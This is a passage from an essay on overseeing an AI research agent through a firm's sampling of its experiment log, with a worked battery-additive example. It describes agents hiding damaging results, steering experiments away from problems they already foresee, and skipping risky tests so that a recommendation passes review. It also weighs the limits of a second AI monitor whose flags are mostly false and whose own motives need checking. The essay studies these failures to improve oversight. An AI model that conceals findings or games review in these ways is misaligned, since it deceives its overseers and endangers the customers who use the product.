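The firm could have a second AI system read every entry. Suppose it flagged damaging entries at the rates Luo and colleagues found for selective reporting in whole projects, which were 67% of projects with the flaw and 27% of projects without it. In a log of 10,000 entries, 500 of them damaging, it would flag 335 damaging entries and 2,565 harmless ones. The engineers would have to find the one flag in nine that mattered, and they might dismiss correct flags because they didn't understand them. The second system would also be choosing what to show, so the firm would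 have to consider its motives too.

The better remedy is to require the agent to record, with each experiment, its current predictions for the outcomes the firm cares about. The engineers can't tell what a 0.3% fall in the additive means, but they would know what to make of a cell that kept only 41% of its capacity after eight years. Recognition would then depend on understanding the outcome, as it does with a certificate. But the firm would again be relying on the agent's honesty, since a prediction can't be verified until the eight years have passed.

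### What never reaches the log

Even a complete log records only what the agent did and wrote down. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that leaves no trace in the log.

The agent may know things it didn't learn from any experiment the firm could sample. An experienced chemist can expect trouble from a formula without running a test. An agent that learned about similar reactions in training could do the same, steer its experiments away from the additive, and leave a log in which every result was genuine and favourable. Only its internal state would contain the reason. *d* would then be zero, so even perfect recognition and unlimited reading of the log wouldn't help.

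The firm might notice that the agent had tested the coating in nine electrolytes but not in the firm's own. But to interpret that choice, like the choice of fifty charging schedules, the firm needs to know what a candid agent would have chosen. It can avoid this problem by choosing some experiments itself, at random from the conditions in which customers will use the cells. Some of those tests would include the additive even if no one suspected it.

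Sampling can also discourage the agent from finding things out. If the firm will read the log, an agent that wants its recommendation accepted has a reason not to run any test that might go badly. Before the firm began sampling, the agent could have run the test and hidden the result, and someone might have found it later. If the agent now skips the test, the log will conceal nothing, but neither party will know how severe the reaction was.
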